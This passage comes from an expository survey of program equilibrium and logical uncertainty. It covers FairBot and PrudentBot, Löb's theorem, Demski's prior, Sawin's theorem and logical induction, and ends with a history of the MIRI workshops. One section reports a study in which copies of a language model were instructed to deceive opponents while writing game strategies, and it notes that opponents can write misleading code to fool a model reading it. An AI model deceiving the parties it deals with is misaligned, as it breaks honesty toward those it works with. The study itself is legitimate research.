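Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when two programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, play each other with the same limit, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had posed in 2022. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is another name for the limited FairBot. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout its code.

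The solution uses this symmetry. Exchanging the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so either both programs find the proof they are looking for or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. The proof system proves only true statements, so this is impossible, and neither program finds a proof. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every limit k.

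Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. They believed they were the first to do this for programs with limited searches. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which covers nine programs, makes a similar claim.

They then put eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, into a simulated population in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Every starting population they tried ended in full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. DupocBot usually survived alongside CooperateBot and another cooperative program. These results assume one answer to the open problem about proof length, which affects the outcome for some pairs of programs. With the opposite answer, about 96 percent of populations reached full cooperation.

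### Is there a best program?

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against FairBot. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to showing that it is the best possible program. One is that no program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't help much. If two modal agents behave differently against even one modal agent, some other modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot.

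An agent can also be safe from exploitation by some kinds of opponent but not others. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. Modal agents can't exploit JustBot because they can't distinguish it from FairBot.

There is also a series of FairBots in which each one cooperates only if it can assume the consistency of a stronger system than the one before it. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with any FairBot beyond some point in the series.

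Barasz and colleagues replied that one shouldn't expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice, and that PrudentBot is probably good enough for the modal agents one would meet. This is reasonable but unproven, and they left open whether a useful definition of the best modal agent exists. Decision theorists have a similar problem with situations that punish someone for using a particular theory. Oesterheld told Filan that most people agree a fair situation should depend only on what the agent does, but he didn't think this was enough. TrollBot supports his doubt, since its choice depends only on its opponent's behaviour.

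In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for, but in other games the choice can be less clear. If two players have to divide a prize, each could write a FairBot that requires a different division, and Löb's theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of modal agents to arbitrary games. A commenter praised the work but considered the approach "increasingly deprecated", and preferred to study decisions using logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

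### When a program can't read or prove everything

Barasz and colleagues considered the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of the set-up. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when each program gets only partial information about its opponent. Suppose you could replace any program you submit with one that acts differently but looks the same to your opponent. Then your opponent can't reward you for cooperating, because you could switch to defecting unnoticed. They proved that if both players can do this, the only stable outcomes with fixed programs are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In their simulations, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information, except for narrow ranges where there was little of it.

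Agents that can't show each other their code could instead commit themselves through an outside mechanism. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras proposes a wrapper around such agents that makes their commitments to cooperate binding. This moves the problem to the wrapper, which all the agents would have to use.

Proof is also a demanding standard. Filan saw proof-based programs as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, and hoped that something like Löb's theorem would still hold for such beliefs. *Self-referential probabilistic logic admits the Payor's Lemma* makes partial progress on this. The lemma is a relative of Löb's theorem: if PA proves □(□S → S) → S, then PA proves S.

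Its proof is short. S trivially implies "□S → S", so □S implies □(□S → S), which by assumption implies S. PA therefore proves □S → S, so it also proves □(□S → S), and by the assumption it proves S. The proof doesn't use a self-referential sentence or the introspection rule, which makes it easier to adapt to degrees of belief. The post applies the lemma to agents that use probabilities to decide whether to cooperate.

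### Simulating the opponent

Oesterheld returned to the idea of running the opponent's program and found a simple way to stop the infinite loop. His program cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 10 percent. Otherwise it runs its opponent, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, each run has a 10 percent chance of stopping the chain, so the chain lasts ten runs on average. The last run returns "cooperate", the run before it copies that, and so on back to the first. Both programs therefore always cooperate, without needing Löb's theorem or a search for proofs. DefectBot exploits the program one time in ten. It gets 3 when it does and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot.

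With three or more players, each simulation may have to start several others, so simulations can multiply faster than the random stops end them. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer dealt with this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that simulations at the same depth stop together. Their programs can support the same wide range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's tests for identical code. They proved that without shared random numbers, programs that only simulate each other can't support all of these outcomes.

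### Language models as players

Language models can write programs for these games and read their opponents' programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, where exact analysis would be impractical. But a model's judgment of a program is not a proof, so FairBot's guarantee against exploitation doesn't apply.

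Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such code. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88 percent of the programs when their class names were hidden, and for 84 percent when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness. Newer models would probably do better, but even a small error rate matters because an opponent can write deliberately misleading code.

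Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. Each game lasted ten rounds. After each game, each copy saw its opponent's latest code and rewrote its own, ten times in all.

The models instructed to be honest lost a few points to the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and closer to tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In a simulation of which types would spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over.

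The programs examined their opponents' code much more in the first game than in later ones. Over ten rounds, a program can reward and punish its opponent's earlier moves, so it has less need to read code than FairBot does in a single round. Tit-for-tat is also common in the models' training data. The experiment shows that models can write workable strategies when opponents can see the code, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not include formal proofs, so it doesn't test whether models would discover cooperation through Löb's theorem.

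## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

FairBot doesn't use evidence that falls short of proof. Mathematicians use such evidence all the time. They have views about how likely the Riemann hypothesis is to be true, and a reasonable first guess at the probability that a very large number N is prime is 1/ln(N). *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, moves from FairBot to logical uncertainty for this reason. An agent that can't finish a proof in time still has to act, and it would do better with a sensible probability than with none.

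### Why probability theory is certain of every theorem

You can know a computer's program and still be unsure of its output. The input might depend on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you might not have worked out the result, for example if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. You can work out the digit by thinking longer, but not how the coin landed.

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about a coin toss but badly for uncertainty about a digit of π. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is, since arithmetic leaves no other possibility, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. For the same reason, every coherent distribution gives each theorem probability 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues,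 2016) uses the example of the digit and traces the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

An obvious repair is to apply the law only after somebody has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking suggested something like this in 1967. The reasoner then doesn't have to know everything, but still has no rule for what probability to give the digit before a proof is found.

Participants in the December 2013 workshop tried to list what a good answer would look like. As Hahn explained in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, they pictured a mathematician who can keep only a finite set S of sentences in mind. This mathematician has to respect a logical equivalence only if some proof of it uses nothing but sentences in S. They wanted the mathematician's starting probabilities, or prior, to have four properties:

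- A program can calculate the prior from S, and can quickly approximate the effect of learning a new axiom.
- As S grows to include every sentence, the probabilities settle down to a coherent distribution, which doesn't depend on the order in which the sentences were added.
- A sentence that is ℓ symbols long has probability at least 2^−ℓ, unless logic rules it out.
- After learning that 90 percent of a long list of statements are true, the mathematician gives each of them a probability of about 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise.

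The last property was hard even to state precisely, and it took up most of the discussion.

### Demski's prior

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) provided the best candidate the participants knew. The method builds a theory at random, one sentence at a time. A random grammar produces sentences, with short ones more likely than long ones, and the method adds each new sentence to a list unless it contradicts the sentences already there. This goes on forever, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears on the list.

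The resulting distribution is coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent list, so it is certain to be added eventually. If A is on the list and A implies B, nothing that contradicts B can be added, so B will eventually be added too. Simple theories are more probable than complicated ones because their axioms are shorter.

Nobody can run this process exactly, since no program can always tell whether a list is consistent, but Demski gave a way to approximate it. To estimate the probability of A, a program draws sentences until either A or its negation comes up, then starts again with an empty list. It spends little time looking for contradictions in the first run and more in each later run. The fraction of runs that end in A approaches A's probability.

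The approximation allows for uncertainty about theorems. In an early run, the program might accept a false claim about a digit of π because it stopped searching before it found the contradiction. The estimate for a true claim therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it as the searches get longer. A commenter on *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff*, an online account of the July 2013 workshop, doubted that this would save any effort, because if a thousand runs give A a probability of 0.7, the program has in a sense proved A 700 times. One reply was that sampling is only one way to calculate the distribution and that a more efficient program could avoid much of the repetition. Another program might check consistency deeply enough to find that 2+2=4 but not to find the trillionth prime.

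### Learning a rule from its cases

Each even number greater than 2 found to be the sum of two primes is a little evidence for Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, we might want its probability to approach 1 as the cases accumulate. Demski's prior doesn't guarantee this. Unless the axioms prove the conjecture, the sentence "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes" stays consistent with all the cases seen so far. The process could therefore still draw that sentence, and the sentence's probability never falls below a fixed positive amount.

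Goldbach's conjecture is a Π₁ statement (a claim that every number passes some computable test), and so is "Peano arithmetic is consistent". A reasoner that became certain of every true Π₁ statement would therefore come to accept that its own axioms were consistent, even though it could never prove this from those axioms. This property was attractive because the workshop was also about self-trust.

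At the July 2013 workshop, Will Sawin proved that it has a serious drawback. The theorem concerns Π₂ statements, which have the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m pass this test". An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. A computer can refute a false Π₁ statement by finding a single exception. It can't refute a false Π₂ statement this way, because a search that has found no twin primes above n so far might still find some later.

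Sawin and Demski's report considers probability distributions that a program can approximate and that meet some plausible coherence conditions. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, if such a distribution converges to probability 1 on every true Π₁ statement, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ statements, which are the next kind up in complexity.

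A version of the liar sentence shows why. Let ℙₜ(φ) be the program's estimate of φ's probability after t steps, and let ℙ(φ) be the number that these estimates tend to. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is equivalent to

for every k and s there is a t > s such that ℙₜ(D) < 1/k.

In words, the estimates for D keep coming arbitrarily close to 0. Since they tend to a limit, that means ℙ(D) = 0. D is a Π₂ statement, because one number n can code both k and s.

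Suppose that D is false. Then for some particular k and s, the statement "ℙₜ(D) ≥ 1/k for every t > s" is true. A computer can check the inequality for each t, so this is a true Π₁ statement and ℙ gives it probability 1. The statement implies that D is false, so by coherence ℙ(D) = 0. But then the estimates tend to 0, which makes D true, a contradiction. So D is true, and therefore ℙ(D) = 0.

This argument reaches a probability of exactly 0 by assuming full coherence, certainty about every true Π₁ statement, and estimates that come from a program, since otherwise arithmetic might have no formula for ℙₜ. To avoid the conclusion, a theory has to give up one of these three assumptions.

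In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues gave up the requirement that a program compute the probabilities. They proposed a distribution whose probabilities for true universal statements converge to 1, and the theorem shows that no program can approximate it. The distribution satisfies a condition Haim Gaifman had proposed earlier, that the probability of "some number has property F" should be the limit of the probabilities of "one of the numbers up to n has property F". Anyone who accepts this condition and is certain of every individual calculation must be certain of every true Π₁ statement, then of every true statement one level up, and so on through all the truths of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that the condition follows from assuming that the variables range over only the ordinary numbers. If we drop this assumption and define the probabilities through provability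 instead, a formula of arithmetic can define them, but no program can compute them.

Marcello Herreshoff suggested at the workshop that the probabilities need not be coherent. If Demski's process drew only Π₁ sentences, it could become certain of the true ones. But it might then never settle some more complicated statement X, so the probabilities of X and "not X" could add up to less than 1. Demski thought this scheme too restrictive, but liked the general idea of weakening coherence.

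Readers of *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* asked whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved Sawin's result in 1982, and the answer was "probably not". No program can approximate the distributions that Gaifman and Snir considered, so their paper is unlikely to include a theorem about distributions that a program can approximate.

### From a frequency to a single case

The July result is about reasoning from individual cases to a general rule. In December, Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior also has trouble with the reverse, using how often a rule holds to assign a probability to a single case.

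Let Q be a property about which the axioms tell us nothing, and suppose we learn that exactly 90 percent of the statements Q(1), Q(2), …, Q(10¹⁰⁰) are true. Q(7) should then have a probability of about 0.9, but Hahn calculated that Demski's process gives about 0.5. The process is equally likely to draw each statement or its negation, so it settles the first 2 × 10⁹⁹ statements it comes to as if by tossing a fair coin. About half of these come out false, which is as many as the 90 percent figure allows, so the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ must be true.

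If the process reached the statements in random order, each would have a one-in-five chance of being settled by a coin toss, so it would be true with probability 0.9. But the process tends to reach short sentences first. Q(7) is very short, so it is almost certainly settled by a coin toss. The same goes for Q(c), where c consists of the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of 7^7^7^7 × π. c is special only in having a short description, whereas most numbers of that size take about a hundred digits to write down. The prior therefore makes easily described cases likely exceptions to the general trend, for no good reason.

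A reader objected online that Hahn had made a mistake about conditional probability. The reader's example used three statements, a, b and c, of which we learn that exactly one is true. Before we learn this, fair coins make all eight combinations of true and false equally likely. Learning it rules out five, and the other three are still equally likely, so each statement has probability 1/3. Under Hahn's method, we would still toss a fair coin for a even after learning this, giving it probability 1/2. The reader's method gives every statement on the long list probability 0.9, as it should.

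Hahn apologised for a rushed write-up but thought the problem was real. Let q be the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true". The process can draw q too, since q is a sentence, and the answer depends on when it does.

| Order in which the process settles the sentences | Probability of q | a, given q | b, given q | c, given q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, q | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, q, b, c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

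The first row is the reader's calculation. In the second row, the process tosses a coin for a and then another for q. Since q can still be true whether or not a is, learning that q is true leaves the probability of a at 1/2. If a is false, then either b or c must be true, with equal chances. This calculation uses conditional probability correctly, so the reader's objection doesn't apply to it.

For the long list, the second row is the better guide. If the process tossed 10¹⁰⁰ fair coins before drawing the 90 percent sentence, the tosses would almost never make exactly 90 percent of the short statements true. So when that sentence is on the list, the process has nearly always drawn it early, and the coin tosses for the short statements still have even odds.

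Demski was also unconvinced, but for a different reason. The process also draws general rules. Once we know the 90 percent figure, a rule such as "Q holds for every number not divisible by 10" becomes much more probable, and that rule is right in most cases. But the statements might follow no simple rule, like the results of an extremely complicated calculation. A commenter in the discussion that followed suggested that more elaborate theories could help. If Q(x) means "F(x) or G(x)", where F and G are as unpredictable as coin tosses, then Q(x) has probability 3/4, and further combinations get closer to 0.9. The commenter granted that the simplest cases might still end up closer to one half. Nobody worked out how large the error is once all such theories are included, so Hahn's 0.5 is best read as a warning about the prior, not as the exact probability it gives.

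The participants left the workshop with three unfinished ideas for a repair. Christiano proposed choosing the coherent distribution that maximises something like entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, because a program could probably calculate it more easily. For the fourth property, Hahn thought the most promising idea was to change what the mathematician learns, from "90 percent of the statements are true" to "a statement picked at random, with short ones more likely, is true with probability 90 percent". This would require new symbols, so that the language could describe how its own sentences are weighted by length. The third idea was to draw groups of sentences at once, since a list that is 90 percent true can be compressed. A reader asked why short sentences should be more likely, and was told that otherwise the prior would no longer favour simple theories, and so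 could not serve as a general account of learning.

### The first digit of an enormous number

Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant next modified Demski's prior so that it draws random computer programs, each of which may print a series of sentences, instead of drawing sentences one by one. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts by Garrabrant, describes the change. The hope was that this prior would learn about the physical world as well as Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it does not, though the post describes its argument as a sketch with a gap at the end.

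Another approach was to set coherence aside and concentrate on frequencies. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked for the probability that 3^3^3^…, a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes, begins with the digit 1. Nobody is ever likely to find out its first digit, but the number is a power of 3, and about 30.1 percent of the powers of 3 begin with a 1. If we know of no pattern that would improve on this figure, 0.301 is the only sensible answer.

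Their algorithm finds such answers by looking for a class of similar statements, giving priority to classes that a short program can pick out. It tests each class for hidden patterns by checking whether true statements are noticeably more or less common in any simple selection from it. They proved that if a sequence of statements is indistinguishable from coin tosses with probability p, the algorithm's answers for it approach p. But the algorithm is not designed to give answers that obey the laws of probability, even in the long run, and they named finding an algorithm that does both as the next step.

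### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, published in September 2016, took that step by treating probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A share price of 50 cents on day n means the sentence has a probability of 50 percent that day. Traders buy and sell at each day's prices while a slow program prints theorems one after another.

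A classical argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always win. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker one, under which a sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

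Suppose, for example, that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for one large n after another. A trader could sell a share each time. If a tenth of the digits turned out to be 7s, the trader would take in 20 cents per share and pay out 10 on average, so the profits would grow without limit. The price therefore can't stay at 20 cents. If no efficient method predicts the digits any better, the price must tend to 10 cents.

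The traders also bet on sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the framework values these bets without waiting for a proof. It considers what a trader's shares would be worth in every "world", meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems printed so far. A share in A and a share in "not A" are together worth $1 in every world, even if no proof will ever settle A. If shares paid out only on a proof, the prices would measure whether a sentence is provable instead of whether it is true.

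The existence proof uses a fixed point, as the proof for reflective distributions did. Oscar Cunningham outlined it in the comments on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), an introduction for mathematicians. The proof first combines all the efficient traders into one, weighting them so that if any of them could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. It then sets each day's prices so that the combined trader has nothing to gain. This is possible because the rules require every trader to respond gradually to prices. For example, a trader may not switch abruptly from buying A at 60 cents to selling it at any higher price. It has to buy less and less as the price approaches 60 cents, so that at some price it does nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's extends, provides such prices for all the sentences at once.

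Many of the properties that people had wanted separately follow from this one condition. The prices converge to a coherent probability distribution. If an efficient program can list a set of theorems, the prices reflect patterns in them long before those statements are proved. A logical inductor also eventually assigns accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and trusts its future probabilities more than its present ones.

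A logical inductor does not become certain of every true Π₁ statement. In the long run, it gives positive probability to any sentence that its axioms can't refute. PA can't refute "PA is inconsistent", so an inductor based on PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that this limitation is unavoidable. If an approximable and coherent distribution were certain of every true Π₁ statement, it would have to give probability 0 to a true sentence like D, which a logical inductor never does.

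Logical inductors partly solve the December problem. Given a long sequence of unpredictable statements, a logical inductor learns how often they are true by seeing how earlier ones turned out. But this is guaranteed only in the limit, so the inductor can assign bad probabilities any finite number of times along the way. Hahn's example asks about one of the simplest statements in a finite list, so the guarantee doesn't settle it.

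Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged other limitations and called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources very inefficiently, and the proofs give only poor bounds on how soon its good properties appear. There is also no way to make it concentrate its computation on a particular conjecture, even when a decision depends on that conjecture.

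In the discussion of Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield said that mathematicians often come to believe a conjecture by analogy with something they already know, and that he saw little of this in the paper. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of its authors, replied that a logical inductor does find some analogies. If efficient programs can list two sequences of hard statements, and corresponding members are usually both true or both false, the probabilities it assigns to corresponding members will converge. Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies match statements one for one. Corfield's own example supports this doubt. Experts came to agree that the Poincaré conjecture was true after William Thurston placed it within a much broader conjecture and found evidence for the broader one. This was a single inference involving two conjectures, with no long sequence for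 an inductor to learn from.

### After logical induction

Some researchers kept looking for a method that, unlike a logical inductor, starts from a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* identified a serious obstacle. Learning that A implies B tends to make A less probable and B more probable. Someone can therefore lower the probability of A by proving that it implies many other statements, or raise it by proving that many other statements imply it. For any prior that a program can compute, a person who chooses the order of the theorems can push a probability up and down as often as they like using only true statements.

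*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's solution. He kept Demski's random list but treated it as a prediction of the order in which theorems will be announced. When somebody proves φ on day n, the reasoner learns "φ is number n on the list" instead of just "φ". Any sentence that is still open might be next on the list, so its probability can't fall below the chance of drawing it next. The same is true of its negation, which keeps the probability from rising too close to 1. A program can calculate the probabilities to any precision, because the draws only have to be consistent in their use of "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check. The probabilities converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences somebody eventually proves, not on the order. This comes close to the second and third properties on the December list. Short sentences still tend to come first,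 though, so the change doesn't obviously help with the fourth.

Not everything on such lists can be achieved. *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* considers rules that assign a probability to every sentence given any consistent theory T. It proves that any coherent rule of this kind must sometimes assign probability 1 to a sentence that T doesn't prove.

Logical induction deals with probabilities but not actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) covers both, with a theory of choice for agents that don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. These agents face a series of decisions, such as a bet on a digit of π or a game against another agent.

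*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) belongs to a line of work that Christiano and others began in 2022, which uses a different kind of reasoning from logical induction. A logical inductor bases its probabilities on track records, giving more weight to prediction methods that have done well so far. A heuristic estimator would use arguments about the particular quantity in question. Its basic rule is to presume that two things are independent until given an argument that they are connected. For example, it would estimate the probability that a large number is divisible by neither 3 nor 5 by multiplying 2/3 by 4/5 to get 8/15, without data on any other numbers.

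## How the results were reached

Almost everything known about how these results were reached comes from the participants or from MIRI. The best evidence is a set of online discussions in which one person points out a mistake and another concedes it. Other evidence comes from the recollections of people who had reason to present the workshops as a success. Anyone can check the proofs, but any account of the order of events and who deserves credit depends on these sources.

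### The November 2012 pilot

Christiano arrived at the pilot with the main idea. He thought that a system could have consistent beliefs about its own probabilities, and that a fixed-point theorem might show this. When Yudkowsky announced the draft on LessWrong in March 2013, he wrote that the four participants had spent the week proving that version after version of the idea either couldn't work or wouldn't lead to a machine that could modify itself. A day after the workshop was due to end, he said, they found one that looked as if it might work.

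Yudkowsky thought the group succeeded because of its goal. It seemed to them that a rational agent ought to be able to reflect on itself somehow, so they kept looking for a way. Otherwise, he wrote, the week would have produced only more impossibility results. He was one participant, writing four months later in a post that he hoped would interest mathematicians in Friendly AI. He didn't describe the failed versions, so we can't tell from his account how many there were or how closely they resembled the final one. The two-way rule that the liar sentence refutes may have been among them.

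A commenter called tickli soon found another error in the draft. The main theorem, as printed, applied the reflection principle only to sentences of the original language L, and not to sentences containing the symbol P, which are the ones that cause trouble. Tickli guessed that the theorem was therefore trivial. Fallenstein, who had not been at the pilot, replied that everyone else seemed to have missed this. The error was only a misprint. L should have been L′, the language with P added, and the proof did establish that stronger statement.

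Fallenstein also found that the theorem didn't cover theories whose own axioms mention P. The axioms of set theory, for example, let one pick out the members of a set that have a given property, but the draft's version excluded properties defined using P, such as "is a sentence with probability above 1/2". Christiano at first thought Fallenstein wanted unrestricted comprehension, a much stronger rule. After they cleared this up, he agreed that the theorem could probably be extended as Fallenstein suggested. He also adopted Fallenstein's simpler proof, using limits of sequences, that the map has a closed graph. Stiennon contributed a textbook reference for the version of Kakutani's theorem that the proof needs.

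### From Masquerade to PrudentBot

The work on cooperation began well before the workshops. LaVictoire traced FairBot to a 2010 LessWrong post by Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation*, a history based on conversations with many of the contributors, covers December 2011 to January 2014. MIRI chose the cooperation work as one of the clearer examples of progress from Friendly AI research, so it had a reason to tell the story favorably. However, LaVictoire's posts from 2012 and the comments on them confirm most of the first half of the history.

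LaVictoire was then a postdoc in mathematics in Madison, Wisconsin. In April 2012 he thought he had formalized timeless decision theory, an informal theory of Yudkowsky's. His program, Masquerade, could play as any of several simpler programs, which he called masks. It tried to prove how each mask would do against the opponent and picked the mask with the best result. It then checked that the opponent would treat Masquerade itself the same way it treated the mask. Without this check, an opponent could cooperate with the mask and defect against Masquerade.

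Few people responded online. When LaVictoire visited the San Francisco Bay Area in July for a rationality workshop, he sought out Yudkowsky, Stiennon, Christiano and others, and their reaction encouraged him to continue. In August he discussed Masquerade with Slepnev, who was also visiting, and Slepnev pointed out a fatal flaw.

The flaw concerned what the programs could prove about each other. To compare its masks, Masquerade had to work out what FairBot would do. When it played DefectBot, for example, Masquerade had to prove that FairBot's search for a proof would fail, which takes a stronger proof system than FairBot's. But when FairBot played Masquerade, FairBot had to prove what Masquerade would do, which required a system as strong as Masquerade's. Strengthening either program's system would mean that the other needed a stronger one too.

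LaVictoire withdrew his claim on LessWrong on August 26. He then tried a FairBot that searched much longer for proofs of cooperation than for proofs of defection. While writing out the lemmas, he saw that he again needed to rule out a shorter proof of the opposite conclusion.

The repair that worked, which LaVictoire posted under the name orthonormal, also changed FairBot. The new version goes up through PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. At each level it looks first for a proof that its opponent cooperates, then for a proof that its opponent defects, and it copies the first move it proves. Against DefectBot, it finds a proof of defection at the lowest level, so other programs don't have to wait for its whole search to fail. Looking for cooperation first ensures that two copies cooperate, because otherwise they might find the mirror-image proof that both defect.

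Masquerade now used the same levels. LaVictoire proved eight lemmas to show that it behaved as he wanted. PA+3 proves that Masquerade defects against DefectBot and cooperates with the new FairBot, and PA+4 proves that two Masquerades cooperate.

orthonormal asked readers to look for errors, and Wei Dai, the inventor of updateless decision theory, found a gap. One lemma needed PA+3 to prove that if PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates too. But FairBot might already have found a proof at a lower level that Masquerade defects. It seemed that PA+3 could rule this out only by assuming its own consistency, which it can't prove. He called the gap "a real problem" and started thinking about it, but Fallenstein had a solution.

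Fallenstein's argument takes place within PA+3 and doesn't assume that PA+3 is consistent. Suppose PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, but FairBot defects. Then FairBot must have found a proof in PA+2 or a weaker system that Masquerade defects. Within PA+3, such a proof implies that Masquerade really does defect. Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 had proved that FairBot cooperates, so PA+3 doesn't prove this. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA+3 must be consistent. But PA+3 proves both that Masquerade cooperates and that it defects, which makes it inconsistent. This contradiction shows that FairBot cooperates.

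Other parts of the later paper appeared in these comments. Fallenstein gave the short proof that two FairBots cooperate, replacing a longer one that LaVictoire had credited to Yudkowsky and others. Another exchange established that two FairBots can cooperate even when their proof systems contradict each other. Dai proposed a simpler program, OpportunisticBot, which defects if a weak system proves that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if only a stronger system can prove it. LaVictoire objected that OpportunisticBot would cooperate with a program that always cooperates but takes a long time to show it. OpportunisticBot would have done better against that program if it had been able to prove less.

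Slepnev wanted a proof that Masquerade was in some sense the best possible program. LaVictoire proposed a test based on regret. A program fails if its author could have improved its result by adding a special rule for one opponent, without simply giving either program a stronger proof system. In October, he found that Masquerade failed. His counterexample was StupidBot, which cooperates with a program if PA+4 can prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade cooperates with StupidBot, although it could have defected without losing StupidBot's cooperation.

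Early in the April 2013 workshop, LaVictoire gave the other participants a tutorial on Masquerade, and their attempts to modify it led to the idea of modal agents. LaVictoire and Bárász then looked for a mechanical way to find out what such agents do against each other. Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program for this, known as a model checker. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano devised PrudentBot.

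Barasz and colleagues found nothing better than Masquerade until they had the model checker, and LaVictoire thought that it also made general theorems about modal agents much easier to prove. He had needed a chain of lemmas for each version of Masquerade, while the model checker could compute the outcome of a game between two reasonably simple agents directly from their formulas. Neither LaVictoire nor MIRI explained how Christiano thought of PrudentBot, though, so the order of events only suggests that the model checker helped. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the checks.

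LaVictoire made a mistake in describing the model checker's results. After he posted the draft in June, a reader asked whether two PrudentBots would cooperate if they used theories of different strength. He answered that they would, and that the group had checked this both formally and with the program, but he then corrected himself. Two PrudentBots cooperate only if each one's stronger proof system can prove that the other's weaker system is consistent. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore doesn't cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. LaVictoire suggested using PA and PA+N for some large N, which would allow cooperation with many more versions of PrudentBot.

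LaVictoire expected it to be easy to prove that any unexploitable agent must eventually do worse than it could against some WaitFairBot, a FairBot whose behaviour can be proved only in a strong proof system. At the September 2013 workshop, Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, found that the proof was harder than LaVictoire had thought. Herreshoff worked on a repair, but it was taking up too much space for a minor result, so LaVictoire removed the claim from the paper.

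In December, Fallenstein found that the draft hadn't properly shown that the moves of two modal agents depend only on their formulas. This gap was more serious because the model checker uses only the formulas. Fallenstein supplied the corrections, and LaVictoire put the revised paper online in January 2014. Barasz and colleagues revised it again in April 2021.

### Demski's proposal and Sawin's theorem

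At the July 2013 workshop, participants spent about a day going through Demski's paper on his prior and then discussed how to improve the prior. No number of confirming cases makes it certain of a general rule. Demski proposed a change that would make it certain of every true Π₁ statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture if that is true.

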